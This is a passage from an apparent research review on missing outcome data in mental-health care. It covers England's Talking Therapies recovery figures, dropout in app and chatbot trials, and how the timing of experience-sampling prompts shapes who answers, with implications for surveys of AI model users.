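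Doncaster contacted a random sample of 893 patients, and 51% responded. The recovery rate at follow-up was 50%, compared with 56% at the end of treatment. Those who responded had finished treatment with significantly lower depression scores than the full group, so the follow-up missed some of the patients who had done worst.

The high completeness figures also exclude anyone who attended fewer than two sessions. In Doncaster, 3,102 people whom the service considered potentially suitable had ended their involvement by the close of the evaluation. Of these, 877 had never attended and 571 had attended once. Counting all 3,102 lowers the share with a final score from 99.6% to 53%. Counting everyone in this way in Newham lowers the share from 88% to 60%.

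Some of these people left for ordinary reasons. Of those who came to Doncaster once, 44% agreed with the service that they needed no further treatment there, and many of them probably went on to other help, such as debt counseling. But 34% stopped responding, as did 42% of those who never attended. The people who stopped responding total about 560, or 18% of the 3,102, and the service did not know how they were.

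### Who counts as treated

Because of the results from Newham and Doncaster, the program, now called NHS Talking Therapies, used questionnaires at every session when it expanded across England. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) gives a recovery rate of 50.1% for the year to March 2026, in which 674,683 referrals ended with a completed course of treatment.

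The recovery rate includes only finished courses of treatment, defined as at least two sessions, so it leaves out anyone who came once and never returned. For December 2025, NHS England (2026) started with 50,951 finished courses and subtracted 2,381 for people whose symptoms had been too mild at the start to count as clinical cases. It then divided the 23,613 recoveries by the remainder to get a rate of 48.6%.

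Scott (2020), in *Ensuring that the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) programme*, objects that studies of the program describe people who complete treatment, although most people drop out. He finds it strange to count two sessions as completing treatment, and he cites a dropout rate of 62.5%. National figures are similar. Moller, Ryans and colleagues (2019), in *The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report*, examined nearly 1.4 million referrals that ended in 2017–18. About 40% of these led to a finished course, 29% ended before the service saw the patient and 29% ended after one appointment. In June 2026, the share finishing a course was 36.2%, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026).

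Scott also argues that the program has added nothing, because an analysis of more than 11,000 clients of earlier counseling services found that between 50% and 60% recovered. Missing data weaken that comparison. Fonagy and Clark (2015) had answered a similar argument from an earlier critic in *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England*. They accept that two sessions is a liberal definition of a course of treatment, but point out that the program obtained outcomes for 97% of the patients who met that definition. Earlier services had outcomes for fewer than 40% of patients, and those patients had probably done better than the rest. A 55% recovery rate among patients who returned a final form may therefore reflect worse results than a 50% rate among nearly all patients who attended at least two sessions.

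Fonagy and Clark have the better case on patients who came at least twice. Scott calls these patients "completers", which is misleading because the program counts people who left after the second session, using whatever score they had. But Fonagy and Clark's reply does not cover people who came only once. Scott (2024), in *‘Thanks, but no thanks’*, notes that there are no published data on them. The service usually has a first questionnaire from each of these people, but no later one to compare it with.

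Scott also objects that nobody outside the program assesses its patients. This matters even when no scores are missing, since a patient who reads answers aloud to the person treating them may want to seem better than they are. In his own study, 90 patients had a separate diagnostic interview, and only a small minority no longer had their disorder after treatment. But all 90 had made a personal injury claim at some point, as Scott acknowledges, so they may not resemble other patients.

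The share of treated patients with complete scores has remained high. *Introducing our series on publicly available mental health data* puts it at 98%. It was published by OpenSAFELY, a project that gives researchers secure access to health records. But only a little over a third of ended referrals lead to a finished course of treatment, so roughly 35 in every 100 ended referrals have both a first and a final score.

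Patients return the program's satisfaction questionnaires far less often. OpenSAFELY reports a completion rate of around 10% for the patient experience questionnaire and warns that this limits the questionnaire's use in research. In 2017–18, 22% of patients who finished a course of treatment answered the questions about it. On average, more than 80% of them chose one of the two most favorable answers, but Moller and colleagues doubt this result because so few patients replied and patients tend to answer such questions positively.

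The same services therefore collect symptom scores from almost all treated patients but opinions from about a tenth. Their patients are evidently willing to answer questions when the answers are part of the session. Most feedback requests in AI products are more like the satisfaction questionnaire, because users can ignore them and still get what they came for.

### Why people leave early

The Newham and Doncaster results suggest that people who stop providing data have done less well. Research on how long people stay in therapy suggests the opposite, because it finds that many leave once they feel well enough. Psychologists call this the good-enough level.

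Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, studied 1,868 clients of routine primary care services who attended between 1 and 12 sessions. They counted a client as improved if the change was too large to be measurement error and took the person from above the clinical cutoff on the CORE-OM to below it. Among the 1,472 clients who started above the cutoff, 88% of those who attended one session improved, compared with 62% of those who attended 12. The correlation between the number of sessions and the improvement rate was −0.91.

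Barkham and colleagues suggest that clients stop when they have improved enough, so those who improve quickly leave early and those who improve slowly stay. This "good-enough" account would explain these numbers without implying that therapy works better the less of it people have. *Rates of Change in Naturalistic Psychotherapy* (Baldwin, Berkeljon and colleagues, 2009) contrasts it with the older view of therapy as a dose. Researchers in that tradition pool patients who had different numbers of sessions and assume that they all improve at the same rate. Under the good-enough account, the rate of improvement should vary with how long a patient ends up staying.

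*Duration of psychological therapy* (Stiles, Barkham and Wheeler, 2015), a much larger study, covered 26,430 patients who attended up to 40 sessions. By the same standard, 60% improved, and the rate was similar however long treatment lasted. This also fits the good-enough account, since a simple dose effect would have made improvement most common among patients treated longest.

Both studies, however, included only patients who had agreed with their therapist to stop and had filled in a final questionnaire. Barkham and colleagues' data therefore cover clients who felt better after one session and agreed to stop, but not those who failed to turn up for a second. The improvement rates in both studies are probably higher than the rate among everyone who started therapy, because patients without a final questionnaire had improved less in Newham and Doncaster.

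In two studies, patients who left treatment early had improved much less than those who finished. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* covers 330 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, of whom 46 dropped out. Only 4 of the 46 (8.7%) had made a clinically significant improvement, compared with 66.9% of those who completed treatment. *Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs* reports improvements of about 1.0 to 1.2 standard deviations for patients who ended therapy as planned, but only 0.2 to 0.4 for those who stopped early. Even people who left for a neutral reason, such as moving house, had improved only slightly. These groups are not directly comparable, because one group of early leavers had averaged 13 sessions and the patients who finished had averaged 28.

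Therapists' records also suggest that few people left because they were well. *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral group therapy for depression in routine practice* (Thimm and Antonsen, 2014) lists the reasons for 25 dropouts. Twelve left because they needed inpatient or individual treatment, and three because their symptoms had eased. In the Strategy Unit's *Interventions to increase engagement with and adherence to NHS Talking Therapies* (2026), staff at one service said that patients were more likely to leave between assessment and treatment, and mentioned people feeling forgotten, having little motivation to start or lacking time. These are the staff's impressions, and low motivation can be a symptom of depression.

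There is little evidence that patients get worse before they drop out, as opposed to failing to improve. In *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care*, only 4 of the 330 patients became reliably worse during treatment. Even if all four dropped out, at least 42 of the 46 dropouts had not become reliably worse by their last questionnaire. The Doncaster data on telephone therapy provide only indirect evidence, because Clark and colleagues compared first and last scores, which does not show whether patients were getting worse over the sessions just before they stopped. In both studies, a patient who got worse after the last questionnaire and stayed away for that reason would look like someone who had merely failed to improve.

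The definition of dropout can also determine whether dropouts count as unwell. *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting* describes three definitions in use: attending fewer than some number of sessions, leaving before recovery, and leaving without the therapist's agreement. Under the second, dropouts are unwell by definition. Different definitions may also help explain why that article cites an average dropout rate of 31% for the English program while Scott cites 62.5%.

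In a fair test, researchers would first classify every departure, without looking at the scores, by whether the patient and therapist had agreed on it. They would then examine each patient's scores over the last few sessions. Scores that had fallen below the clinical cutoff would support the good-enough account, and rising scores would support deterioration. Flat scores above the cutoff would suggest that the treatment had not helped. Researchers would also need to contact a sample of the leavers some weeks later and get answers from nearly all of them, because the last score doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

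Both accounts are probably right about some people, so the direction of the bias depends on how many people fit each. If 88% of people who leave by agreement have recovered, as in Barkham and colleagues' one-session group, and 9% of other early leavers have, as in the PTSD study, then about 60% of early leavers would need to have left by agreement for the group to match Doncaster's 56% recovery rate. Excluding early leavers would make the service look better than it was if that share were smaller, and worse if it were larger. The 60% is only an illustration because the two rates come from different patients and different scales.

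Therapists can usually record whether an ending was planned, but developers of AI assistants usually can't, because users like Maria rarely say that they are stopping for good.

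## Dropout in trials and everyday use of mental-health apps and chatbots

Mental-health apps resemble AI assistants more than therapy does, because people can abandon an app without telling anyone. In *The Law of Attrition*, Eysenbach (2005) argued that in any trial of an online health program, a substantial share of participants will stop using the program or leave the trial. This law is a generalization from several trials rather than a precise prediction, and he wanted researchers to measure attrition instead of glossing over it.

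### Leaving the study and leaving the product

Eysenbach distinguished between participants who stop using the program (nonusage attrition) and those who stop answering the researchers' questionnaires (dropout attrition), and a person can do one without the other.

In a randomized trial of MoodGym, a website that offers cognitive behavioral therapy for depression in five modules, far more people failed to finish the program than stopped answering questionnaires. Only 41 of the 182 people in the MoodGym group (22.5%) completed all five modules, but about 75% answered questionnaires after six weeks. At least half of the group therefore stayed in the study without finishing the program. Research assistants contacted the trial participants, but nobody contacted casual visitors to the public website, where only 97 of 19,607 (0.5%) finished.

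The two kinds of attrition affect a trial's results differently. As *Attrition Revisited* explains, nonusage leads a trial to underestimate what a program could do for someone who used it as intended. If every nonuser still answered the final questionnaire, the average would at least be correct for everyone offered the program. When people don't answer it, researchers can't know how the program affected them.

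Surveys inside a product lack this advantage, because every user who stops using the product also stops answering the survey. Eysenbach suspected that the two kinds of attrition are related even in trials, because people who lose interest in a program also lose interest in questionnaires about it.

### How quickly people stop using apps

Usage logs give a more realistic picture than trials of how long people keep an app. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) analyzed data from August 2017 to July 2018 on 93 free Android apps for anxiety, depression or emotional wellbeing, each with at least 10,000 installs. The data came from a commercial panel of people who had agreed to share their app usage.

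For each app, the researchers took everyone who opened it on the day they installed it and calculated the daily share who opened it over the next 30 days. For the median app, 3.9% of these people opened it on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. A survey shown in the median app on day 30 could therefore have reached at most 33 of every 1,000 people who had tried it.

This measure misses anyone who still uses an app but didn't open it that day. The median for breathing-exercise apps was 0.0% on day 30, compared with 6.1% for apps that track mood or symptoms. Some people may open a breathing app only when they feel panicky, so a zero doesn't mean everyone had given up on it. The developers of PTSD Coach, an app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, reported that 41.6% of users were still using it a month after installing it and 19.4% after six months. Part of the gap between 3.3% and 41.6%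 may come from how each team defined continued use.

The logs also predate chatbots built on large language models, and people use a general assistant for many things besides their mood. If Maria stopped talking to an assistant about her divorce but kept using it for spreadsheets, she would count as a returning user and could still see a survey. A general assistant may therefore lose fewer people from its surveys than a mental-health app does. But researchers couldn't tell from Maria's return whether the conversations about her divorce had helped.

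Trials lose a much smaller share of people. According to HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025), Liu and colleagues pooled 79 randomized trials of apps for depression and anxiety and found attrition of 18.6%, rising to 28.4% by follow-up. They noted that face-to-face psychotherapy trials lose about 17%. But trial participants are unusually willing. About 92% of them started using the app they received, whereas uptake in everyday settings has been as low as 2% in some countries.

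Trials of chatbots have had similar losses. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomized trials published up to June 2022. On average, 21.8% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete the questionnaire at the end of treatment. The rate was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones, but rates in individual trials ranged from 0% to 71%. Most of the chatbots followed scripted rules, and only 12 of the 41 used any form of AI.

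The published averages for attrition may also be too low. In *The Law of Attrition Revisited* (2006), Christensen and Mackinnon remarked that Eysenbach's paper had prompted little debate, although attrition was clearly a major problem. Eysenbach replied under the same title (2006) that some authors seemed to hide high attrition, perhaps because they feared that journals would reject their papers. Consistent with this, Jabir and colleagues found that small studies with high attrition appeared to be missing from the literature on shorter chatbot trials.

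Eysenbach proposed a trial design that sets early leavers aside and studies the people who stay. Researchers would wait until the uninterested participants had left, then randomly withdraw the program from half of those who remained. The comparison would be fair, but he acknowledged that its result would apply only to people who end up using the program. A developer who tests a new model on long-standing users faces the same limit, because anyone an earlier version drove away is in neither group.

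### Higher dropout in the app group

An overall dropout rate does not show why people left. Comparing dropout between randomly assigned groups is more informative, because any systematic difference must result from what each group received.

Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz compared dropout between app and comparison groups in a 2020 meta-analysis of smartphone programs for mental health, whose method Jabir and colleagues later followed. The odds of dropping out were 1.87 times as high for people who received an app as for people who were on a waiting list or received nothing (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.41). If 20% of a waiting list dropped out, this ratio would mean that about 32% of the app group did. When the comparison group received another active treatment, the odds ratio was only 1.13 (0.91 to 1.42), which is compatible with no difference.

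The same pattern appears in trials of chatbots. In the shorter trials, Jabir and colleagues found a dropout ratio of 1.52 for chatbots compared with waiting lists and 0.96 compared with active treatments. They label these figures as log odds ratios but interpret them as ordinary odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Across all the trials, the ratio was 1.28.

Later meta-analyses also find higher dropout with apps, but the size of the difference is less certain. Liu and colleagues found that the risk of dropping out was 49% higher with an app than on a waiting list. However, their prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects across trials, ran from a risk ratio of 0.34 to 6.48, so in some settings dropout may be lower with an app. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (2026) covers 169 trials with 41,807 participants and reports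 average dropout rates of 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups, an odds ratio of about 1.25. Those comparison groups included other kinds of control as well as waiting lists.

One plausible explanation is that some people quit a program because they find the exercises tedious or feel no better, while people on a waiting list have no exercises to do and may stay because they will get the app later. This would explain why dropout is similar when both groups have a program to work through. If this is right, an app group tends to lose the people whom the app is not helping, and the remaining scores make the app look better than it is.

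But dropout rates can't establish this, because they contain no information about the leavers' final scores. Suppose an app group has 100 people, of whom 60 improve by 8 points and 40 don't improve at all. The average improvement is 4.8 points. If 32 people drop out, the average among the other 68 depends on who they were:

| Who drops out | Average improvement among those who stay |
|---|---|
| 32 people at random | 4.8, on average |
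| 32 people who did not improve | 7.1 |
| 32 people who improved | 3.3 |

The dropout rate is 32% in every row, so all three cases would produce the same odds ratio. Equal dropout between groups doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because an app group might lose people who got worse while the other group loses the same number of people who had recovered.

Researchers have scores from the start of the trial for people who later dropped out, but these have not shown a consistent difference between them and those who stayed. Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz found no participant characteristic that reliably predicted dropout. Among chatbot trials that examined symptom severity at the start, Jabir and colleagues found that more severe symptoms predicted dropout in two of six shorter trials and none of six longer ones. In one trial, the people who dropped out had reported more positive emotion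 at the start than those who stayed. All these scores were collected before people used the program, but bias depends on how they changed afterwards.

Jabir and colleagues compared dropout in trials of chatbots with and without a symptom tracker. In trials without a tracker, the odds of dropping out were 1.44 times as high among people who received the chatbot as among those who did not. In trials with a tracker, they were 1.02 times as high. This may mean that regular questions about mood help to keep people involved, or at least don't drive them away. The evidence is weak, however, because the comparison is between different trials, and chatbots with trackers may have differed in other ways.

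### Unfinished courses and missing scores

Web-based therapy offers more detail about who stops responding, because the service records how far each person gets in the course. In *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021) studied 6,701 people who had started a course at MindSpot, a national online clinic in Australia. The course had five lessons over eight weeks. Participants answered the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a questionnaire about general distress at the start, after four and eight weeks, and at a later follow-up.

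At eight weeks, 2,430 people (36%) did not answer despite weekly reminders by email and telephone. The number of lessons a person had opened was by far the best predictor of whether they would answer.

| Lessons completed | People | No answer at eight weeks | Estimated fall in depression score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,102 | 10% | 49% (48–51) |
| 4 | 653 | 49% | 42% (37–47) |
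| 3 | 718 | 78% | 35% (28–42) |
| 2 | 715 | 92% | 33% (20–45) |
| 1 | 513 | 95% | 29% (13–45) |

The odds of being missing were about 160 times as high for people who completed one lesson as for people who completed all five. As Eysenbach expected, most people who stopped answering had also stopped using the program before the end (roughly 2,000 of 2,430, based on the rates in the table). The number of lessons completed explained about 60% of the variation in who was missing, while age, the strongest demographic predictor, explained only about 4%.

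People who completed fewer lessons also improved less. Depression fell by an estimated 29% among those who completed one lesson and 49% among those who completed five. For general distress, the estimates were 18% and 38%. The pattern for anxiety was less regular, with estimated falls of 40% after one lesson, 35% after three and 49% after five. These results make it unlikely that people usually leave once they feel well enough, because those who left early would then have improved at least as much as the others.

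The study does not show why the two went together, because three different explanations would produce the same table. The later lessons may have helped, or people who were not improving may have given up. An outside event, such as losing a job, could also have made a person more depressed and left them with no time for the course.

Karin and colleagues then estimated the missing people's PHQ-9 scores at eight weeks. Those who answered averaged 6.3. Assuming that the missing people resembled them gave the same average, and adjusting for age, gender or education barely changed this estimate. It rose to 8.1 when the model accounted for lessons completed, and to 8.8 when it also accounted for symptoms at the start. The missing people had started at 13.1, so the model still implies that they improved considerably, but less than those who answered.

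With that estimate, the average for all 6,701 people would be about 7.2 instead of 6.3. Reporting only the people who answered would make the group look almost a point better on the 27-point scale. If the missing people had stayed at their last recorded scores, which averaged 10.4, the overall average would be 7.8. If they had stayed at their starting scores, it would be 8.8.

The final scores of the missing people are unknown, so the model estimates them from people who got equally far in the course and did answer. Of the 513 people who completed only one lesson, only about 26 answered at eight weeks, and their answers largely determine the estimate for the other 487 or so. Those 26 may have answered because they were unusually conscientious or unusually well. If so, even 8.8 is too low.

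Karin and colleagues call the missing answers nonignorable, which usually means missing not at random (MNAR). But their evidence concerns lessons completed and symptoms at the start, both of which the clinic had on record, so the answers could also be missing at random (MAR).

Even the least active group seems to have improved on average. The results support the idea that people who drop out do less well than those who stay, but not that they typically get worse. An average improvement of 29% could still include some people who got worse, and they might have been the least likely to answer.

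### Chatbot studies with very different losses

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes a 2025 trial in which Heinz and colleagues lost only 7 of 210 participants over eight weeks. They were testing Therabot, a chatbot that uses a language model trained further on mental-health conversations. The participants had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list.

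Depression scores fell by 6.13 points in the chatbot group after four weeks and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. The seven missing participants could not plausibly account for this difference. If all seven were in the chatbot group and the other 99 improved by an average of 6.13 points, each of the seven would have had to worsen by about 47 points for the group's average improvement to match the waiting list's, and the scale only goes up to 27. If the averages covered only the participants with depression, about 71 per group, each of the seven would still have had to worsen by 29 points. However, participants knew whether they had the chatbot and rated their own symptoms, which also weakens the comparison.

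The conditions that kept people in this trial are unusual for a consumer product. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* notes that participants had volunteered through an advertising campaign and gone through screening. During the first four weeks, they received daily reminders to talk to Therabot. Staff reviewed every reply after the chatbot sent it and contacted participants when a reply was inappropriate. Even so, the number of messages each participant sent ranged from one to 1,557, with an average of 260.

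By contrast, the trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had results for only the 981 of its 2,539 recruits who completed it. Results from the other 61% could change almost any conclusion about the whole group. For example, if half of the 981 had become less lonely, the share of all recruits who became less lonely could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. This range may be too wide if many recruits never began the trial, but estimating the outcome for people who started and then left would require data about them.

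Some studies also exclude people who used the chatbot too little. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems*, a review of chatbot research, describes one by Suganuma and colleagues that began with 559 people in a chatbot group and 2,109 in a control group. By the second questionnaire, 132 chatbot users (24%) and 1,846 controls (88%) had dropped out, the reverse of the usual pattern in comparisons with waiting lists. The researchers then excluded another 236 chatbot users who had taken part on fewer than 15 days.

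| Study | At the start | Missing or excluded | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot trial | 106 chatbot, 104 waiting list | 7 across both groups | 97% |
| ChatGPT trial | 2,539 recruited | 1,558 did not meet the criteria for completion | 39% |
| Suganuma and colleagues | 559 chatbot, 2,109 control | 368 chatbot, 1,846 control | 34% of chatbot group, 12% of control group |

Suganuma and colleagues ended up comparing 191 people who had used the chatbot on at least 15 days with 263 controls who had answered twice. Neither group represents the people who started. If people who disliked the chatbot or felt worse tended to use it on fewer than 15 days, excluding them would raise the chatbot group's average even if the chatbot had no effect. The control group had no comparable requirement.

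The 236 excluded people had apparently answered the second questionnaire, since they were among the 427 chatbot users who had not dropped out of the study. Their scores could have helped show how people who used the chatbot little were doing. Nonusage need not create missing data, but it did here because the researchers excluded these people.

Studies that only follow a chatbot's or app's own users lose people in the same way and have no control group. Baumel and colleagues cite a finding that 3.5% of users of Happify, an app that offers activities to improve mood, completed an assessment after six weeks. A before-and-after comparison would leave out everyone else, and the change it measured would include any improvement that would have happened without the app. Depression scores on Therabot's waiting list, for example, fell by 2.63 points.

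### Evidence from people who had left

To learn whether people leave because they are getting worse, researchers have to reach them afterwards. Researchers in web-based therapy have done this on a small scale. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Wish you were here* summarizes a 2018 study by Karin and colleagues of 820 people in three randomized trials. At the end of treatment, 138 did not answer. Of these, 55 completed the follow-up questionnaire three months later and 83 remained missing.

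Karin and colleagues later reported that, in this earlier work, people who completed little of the program improved by 21%, compared with 49% for those who completed most of it. This agrees with the MindSpot results. But the 55 people who came back may have been doing better than the 83 who never did, and an answer given three months later doesn't show how someone felt when they stopped.

The published results of the three chatbot studies include no comparable follow-up of people who left. Too few people left the Therabot trial to learn much about them, the ChatGPT results cover only people who completed the trial, and Suganuma and colleagues removed light users from their analysis. The claim that AI users who are getting worse quietly drop out is therefore inferred from app trials, web-based courses and therapy services like those in Doncaster and Newham.

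## Experience-sampling studies of missed prompts and timing

In app trials and therapy records, when someone doesn't respond, their last score may be weeks old. In experience sampling, researchers ask people about their present state several times a day, usually by phone, so the last score may be only a few hours old. They can also vary when a question appears and see whether the answers change.

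### Three ways to schedule a prompt

Researchers can send prompts at random times, at fixed times or after an event. The three schedules would estimate different averages even if people answered every prompt.

When prompts arrive at random times, every waking moment has the same chance of being sampled, so the answers estimate how a person feels on average across the day. Researchers often spread the prompts out to avoid clusters. In the nine studies pooled in *Reported Affect Changes as a Function of Response Delay*, a wristwatch beeped ten times a day, at a random moment within each 90-minute window from 7:30 to 22:30. Lathia, Rachuri and colleagues, in *Contextual Dissonance* (2013), object that random prompts seldom catch rare events. This is a problem for studying those events, but in an average over the day, an hour-long event should count for only an hour.

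Prompts sent at fixed times estimate average wellbeing only at those times. Prompts at 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. never record how someone feels at midnight, which may be when they feel worst. This matters less for tracking change if the daily pattern of wellbeing stays the same. But people also learn when to expect a fixed prompt and may plan around it.

Surveys sent after an event estimate how people feel, on average, after that event. If a survey follows every conversation with an assistant, it measures how people feel after conversations, which can be far from how they feel the rest of the time, as the earlier arithmetic on timing showed.

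Some schedules mix these types. Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, chose random times within the day, but the notification appeared only when the person next used their phone, to avoid disturbing normal phone use. If the person didn't pick up the phone during the time window, no prompt appeared and the researchers left the occasion out of their analysis. They therefore sampled only moments of phone use, so someone who ignored the phone all afternoon because of low mood would count neither as answering nor as missing a prompt.

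### Does low mood predict a missed prompt?

A missed prompt leaves no record of the person's mood, so researchers usually use the person's previous answer instead. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* took this approach with adults in Germany who were starting outpatient therapy. Over seven days, they answered 85% of prompts on average, and everyone answered at least half. Neither suicidal thoughts (P = .86) nor a feeling of being trapped (P = .10) at an earlier prompt predicted a missed one. Each additional unit of suicidal thinking was associated with about 1% lower odds of a missed prompt, but given the standard error, the odds could also be up to about 9% higher.

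The researchers concluded that the answers were probably missing at random (MAR). Their result is compatible with that, but recorded answers alone can't establish it.

Prompt spacing did predict missed answers in that study. Each extra minute since the previous prompt was associated with about 1% lower odds of missing the next one. The researchers call this effect very small, but if the estimate is right, an extra hour would lower the odds by roughly 45%. The schedule may therefore have mattered much more than the patients' state of mind.

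Reiter and Schoedel ran a much larger test of the same question. Their final sample was 592 adults in Germany, who received 26,750 prompts over two 14-day periods in 2020 and answered 20,907 of them (78.2%). They used 402 variables about each prompt and its recipient to train statistical models to predict which prompts people would miss. They measured success by the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen answered prompt as more likely to be answered than a randomly chosen missed one. The best model scored 0.723, where random guessing would score 0.5.

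Most of that success came from data on how people had behaved earlier in the study, especially the share of earlier prompts they had answered. Without these data, the score fell to 0.590. The psychological variables were mood, stress and how the person had described their situation, all from the last prompt they had answered. Leaving these out lowered the score by less than 0.001, and none of them was among the 20 most useful predictors.

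The model's use of people's record of answering earlier prompts could have hidden an effect of mood. If someone had been low for weeks and had answered few prompts as a result, their low answer rate would already reflect their mood. Reiter and Schoedel therefore repeated the analysis without this record, and the ranking of the other groups of variables barely changed. Personality traits and usual mood, measured in separate questionnaires, still contributed very little.

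Earlier work mostly agrees. Reiter and Schoedel cite a study in which people who had missed one prompt were more likely to miss the next, and another in which aggressive behavior at the previous prompt made no difference. They also cite a meta-analysis by Wrzus and Neubauer, which found that people missed between 10% and 30% of prompts on average. Of the design features it examined, such as the number and length of questionnaires, only incentives clearly affected how many prompts people answered.

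Comparisons between people, as opposed to moments, give a mixed picture:

- *A pilot study on ecological momentary assessment in asylum-seeking children and adolescents* sent 42 prompts to each of 40 participants, who answered 40.5%. Response rates were unrelated to any of the symptoms measured (all p-values above .31), but a sample of 40 would often miss even a moderate correlation.
- Murray, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Respondent characteristics associated with adherence in a general population ecological momentary assessment*, studied 255 people over two weeks. Before adjustment for other characteristics, people with lower self-control or more aggression answered fewer prompts. People who injured themselves more answered more of them, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about silent distress would expect.
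- *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment Protocols in Children and Adolescents* reviewed studies of young people. Six studies of clinical groups tested whether having the illness predicted the response rate, and none found a link. Two studies of nonclinical groups did find a link with participants' mood at the start.

People with major depression also answer most prompts while they remain in a study. *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention* counted sixteen studies with response rates above 85%, five between 70% and 84%, and four at 65%. But it lists worsening symptoms as one of eight reasons patients dropped out. Low mood may therefore affect whether people stay in a study more than whether they answer each prompt, and a study of skipped prompts would not detect the effect on dropout.

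### Why the null results may not carry over

Researchers often exclude the people who answer least before they start the analysis. The nine pooled studies left out anyone who had answered fewer than a third of the prompts. Reiter and Schoedel started with 850 recruits and excluded, among others, those who answered fewer than 20% of their prompts or five or fewer in total. This was reasonable because the panel paid people separately for each part of the study, and some had evidently ignored this part. But if severe depression makes someone stop answering almost completely, these cutoffs would exclude that person too.

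Response rates in these studies are also far higher than in consumer products, so the same link between mood and answering biases the average less. By Meng's identity, a correlation of 0.1 between the two would shift the average by about 0.05 standard deviations at a response rate of 78%, but by about 0.34 at the 8.1% of the earlier 1,000-user example. A correlation too weak to matter in a study of paid volunteers could therefore seriously bias an app's results.

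Some researchers also disagree about how to classify the remaining gaps. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives the example of someone who won't answer during a marital dispute, and treats the missing answer as probably missing at random (MAR). Reiter and Schoedel use the same example for answers missing not at random (MNAR). Their argument is stronger if the researcher doesn't know about the dispute, which will nearly always be the case.

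### What phone sensors add

Phones can record where people are and what they are doing even when they miss a prompt, so researchers don't have to rely only on people's previous answers. In Reiter and Schoedel's study, an app logged location, movement, sound, light and phone use. People answered more often at home and, to a lesser extent, at work, and less often on trains, in cars and in noisy places.

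These effects were small. On a common scale, being at home had a weight of 0.10 and rail travel −0.07, compared with 0.50 for the share of earlier prompts answered. Removing all information about the physical setting lowered the model's score by only 0.007. Reiter (2025), in *New Approaches to Methodological ESM Research*, lists public transport among the places where people were more likely to respond, but the published coefficient for rail travel is negative.

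Physical activity didn't predict missed prompts among low-income older adults. *Feasibility and acceptability of 7-day smartphone-based, activity-triggered Ecological Momentary Assessment* compared step counts in the 15 minutes before and after each prompt. Each additional standard deviation of steps was associated with 0.97 times the odds of missing a prompt (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.15), which is compatible with no effect. Time of day and day of the week made no clear difference either.

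Phone sensors also miss data. Kiang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Sociodemographic characteristics of missing data in digital phenotyping* that phones belonging to 211 people failed to collect about 19% of the expected movement data and 27% of the expected location data. People can switch off location tracking, forget to charge the phone or delete the app, and someone who has withdrawn from everything might do any of these.

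Even with complete sensor data, researchers would know more about a person's surroundings than about their state of mind. If a phone is at home at 3 p.m., its owner could be enjoying a day off or unable to face going to work.

### Experiments with the trigger

Lathia and colleagues tested whether the event that triggers a prompt affects people's answers. In August 2012 they collected data from 22 unpaid volunteers, whose phones used a different trigger each week, in one of two random orders. Two triggers used the microphone, one sending a prompt as soon as it detected sound and the other at the next silence. Both also sent a prompt after an hour without sound. The third trigger sent a prompt after a phone call or text message, and the fourth after the screen had been on for 30 to 90 seconds. Volunteers then rated how positive and how negative they felt.

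| Trigger | Prompts answered | Average response rate per person | Positive mood | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, immediately | 127 of 138 | 68% | 3.25 | 1.73 |
| Sound, after the next silence | 116 of 144 | 73% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| Call or text message | 78 of 92 | 62% | 3.40 | 2.05 |
| Screen in use | 85 of 113 | 71% | 3.69 | 1.39 |

Negative mood was highest after calls and messages, and significantly higher than with the screen trigger (p = 0.003) or the delayed sound trigger (p = 0.001). For positive mood, the only difference significant at the 5% level was between the screen and immediate sound triggers (p = 0.039). Answers to other questions also varied by trigger. People reported being alone at 33% of prompts with the screen trigger, but at 61% with the immediate sound trigger.

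With 22 people, these results are only suggestive. Lathia and colleagues made twelve comparisons of mood and, in their tests, treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people. Many participants left before the month ended, so each trigger reached a somewhat different group. The differences could come from the moments the triggers selected, the annoyance of being interrupted, or who was still taking part.

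The sensor records make the first of these explanations plausible. Lathia and colleagues divided the day into 15-minute periods and checked which periods each trigger would have selected. People were moving in 11% of all periods, but in 27% of those with sound and 33% of those with a call or message. A trigger based on communication would therefore make people look about three times as active as they were, even if every record were accurate.

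*Side Effects of Experience-Sampling Protocols* describes a larger, preregistered four-week experiment with 395 people. Prompts came at fixed or varying times, and either directly after the person unlocked their phone or some time later. People were more likely to answer prompts that came some time after unlocking, though they took longer to do so. Their reported states did not differ between schedules, and Reiter confirms in his thesis that this includes momentary wellbeing.

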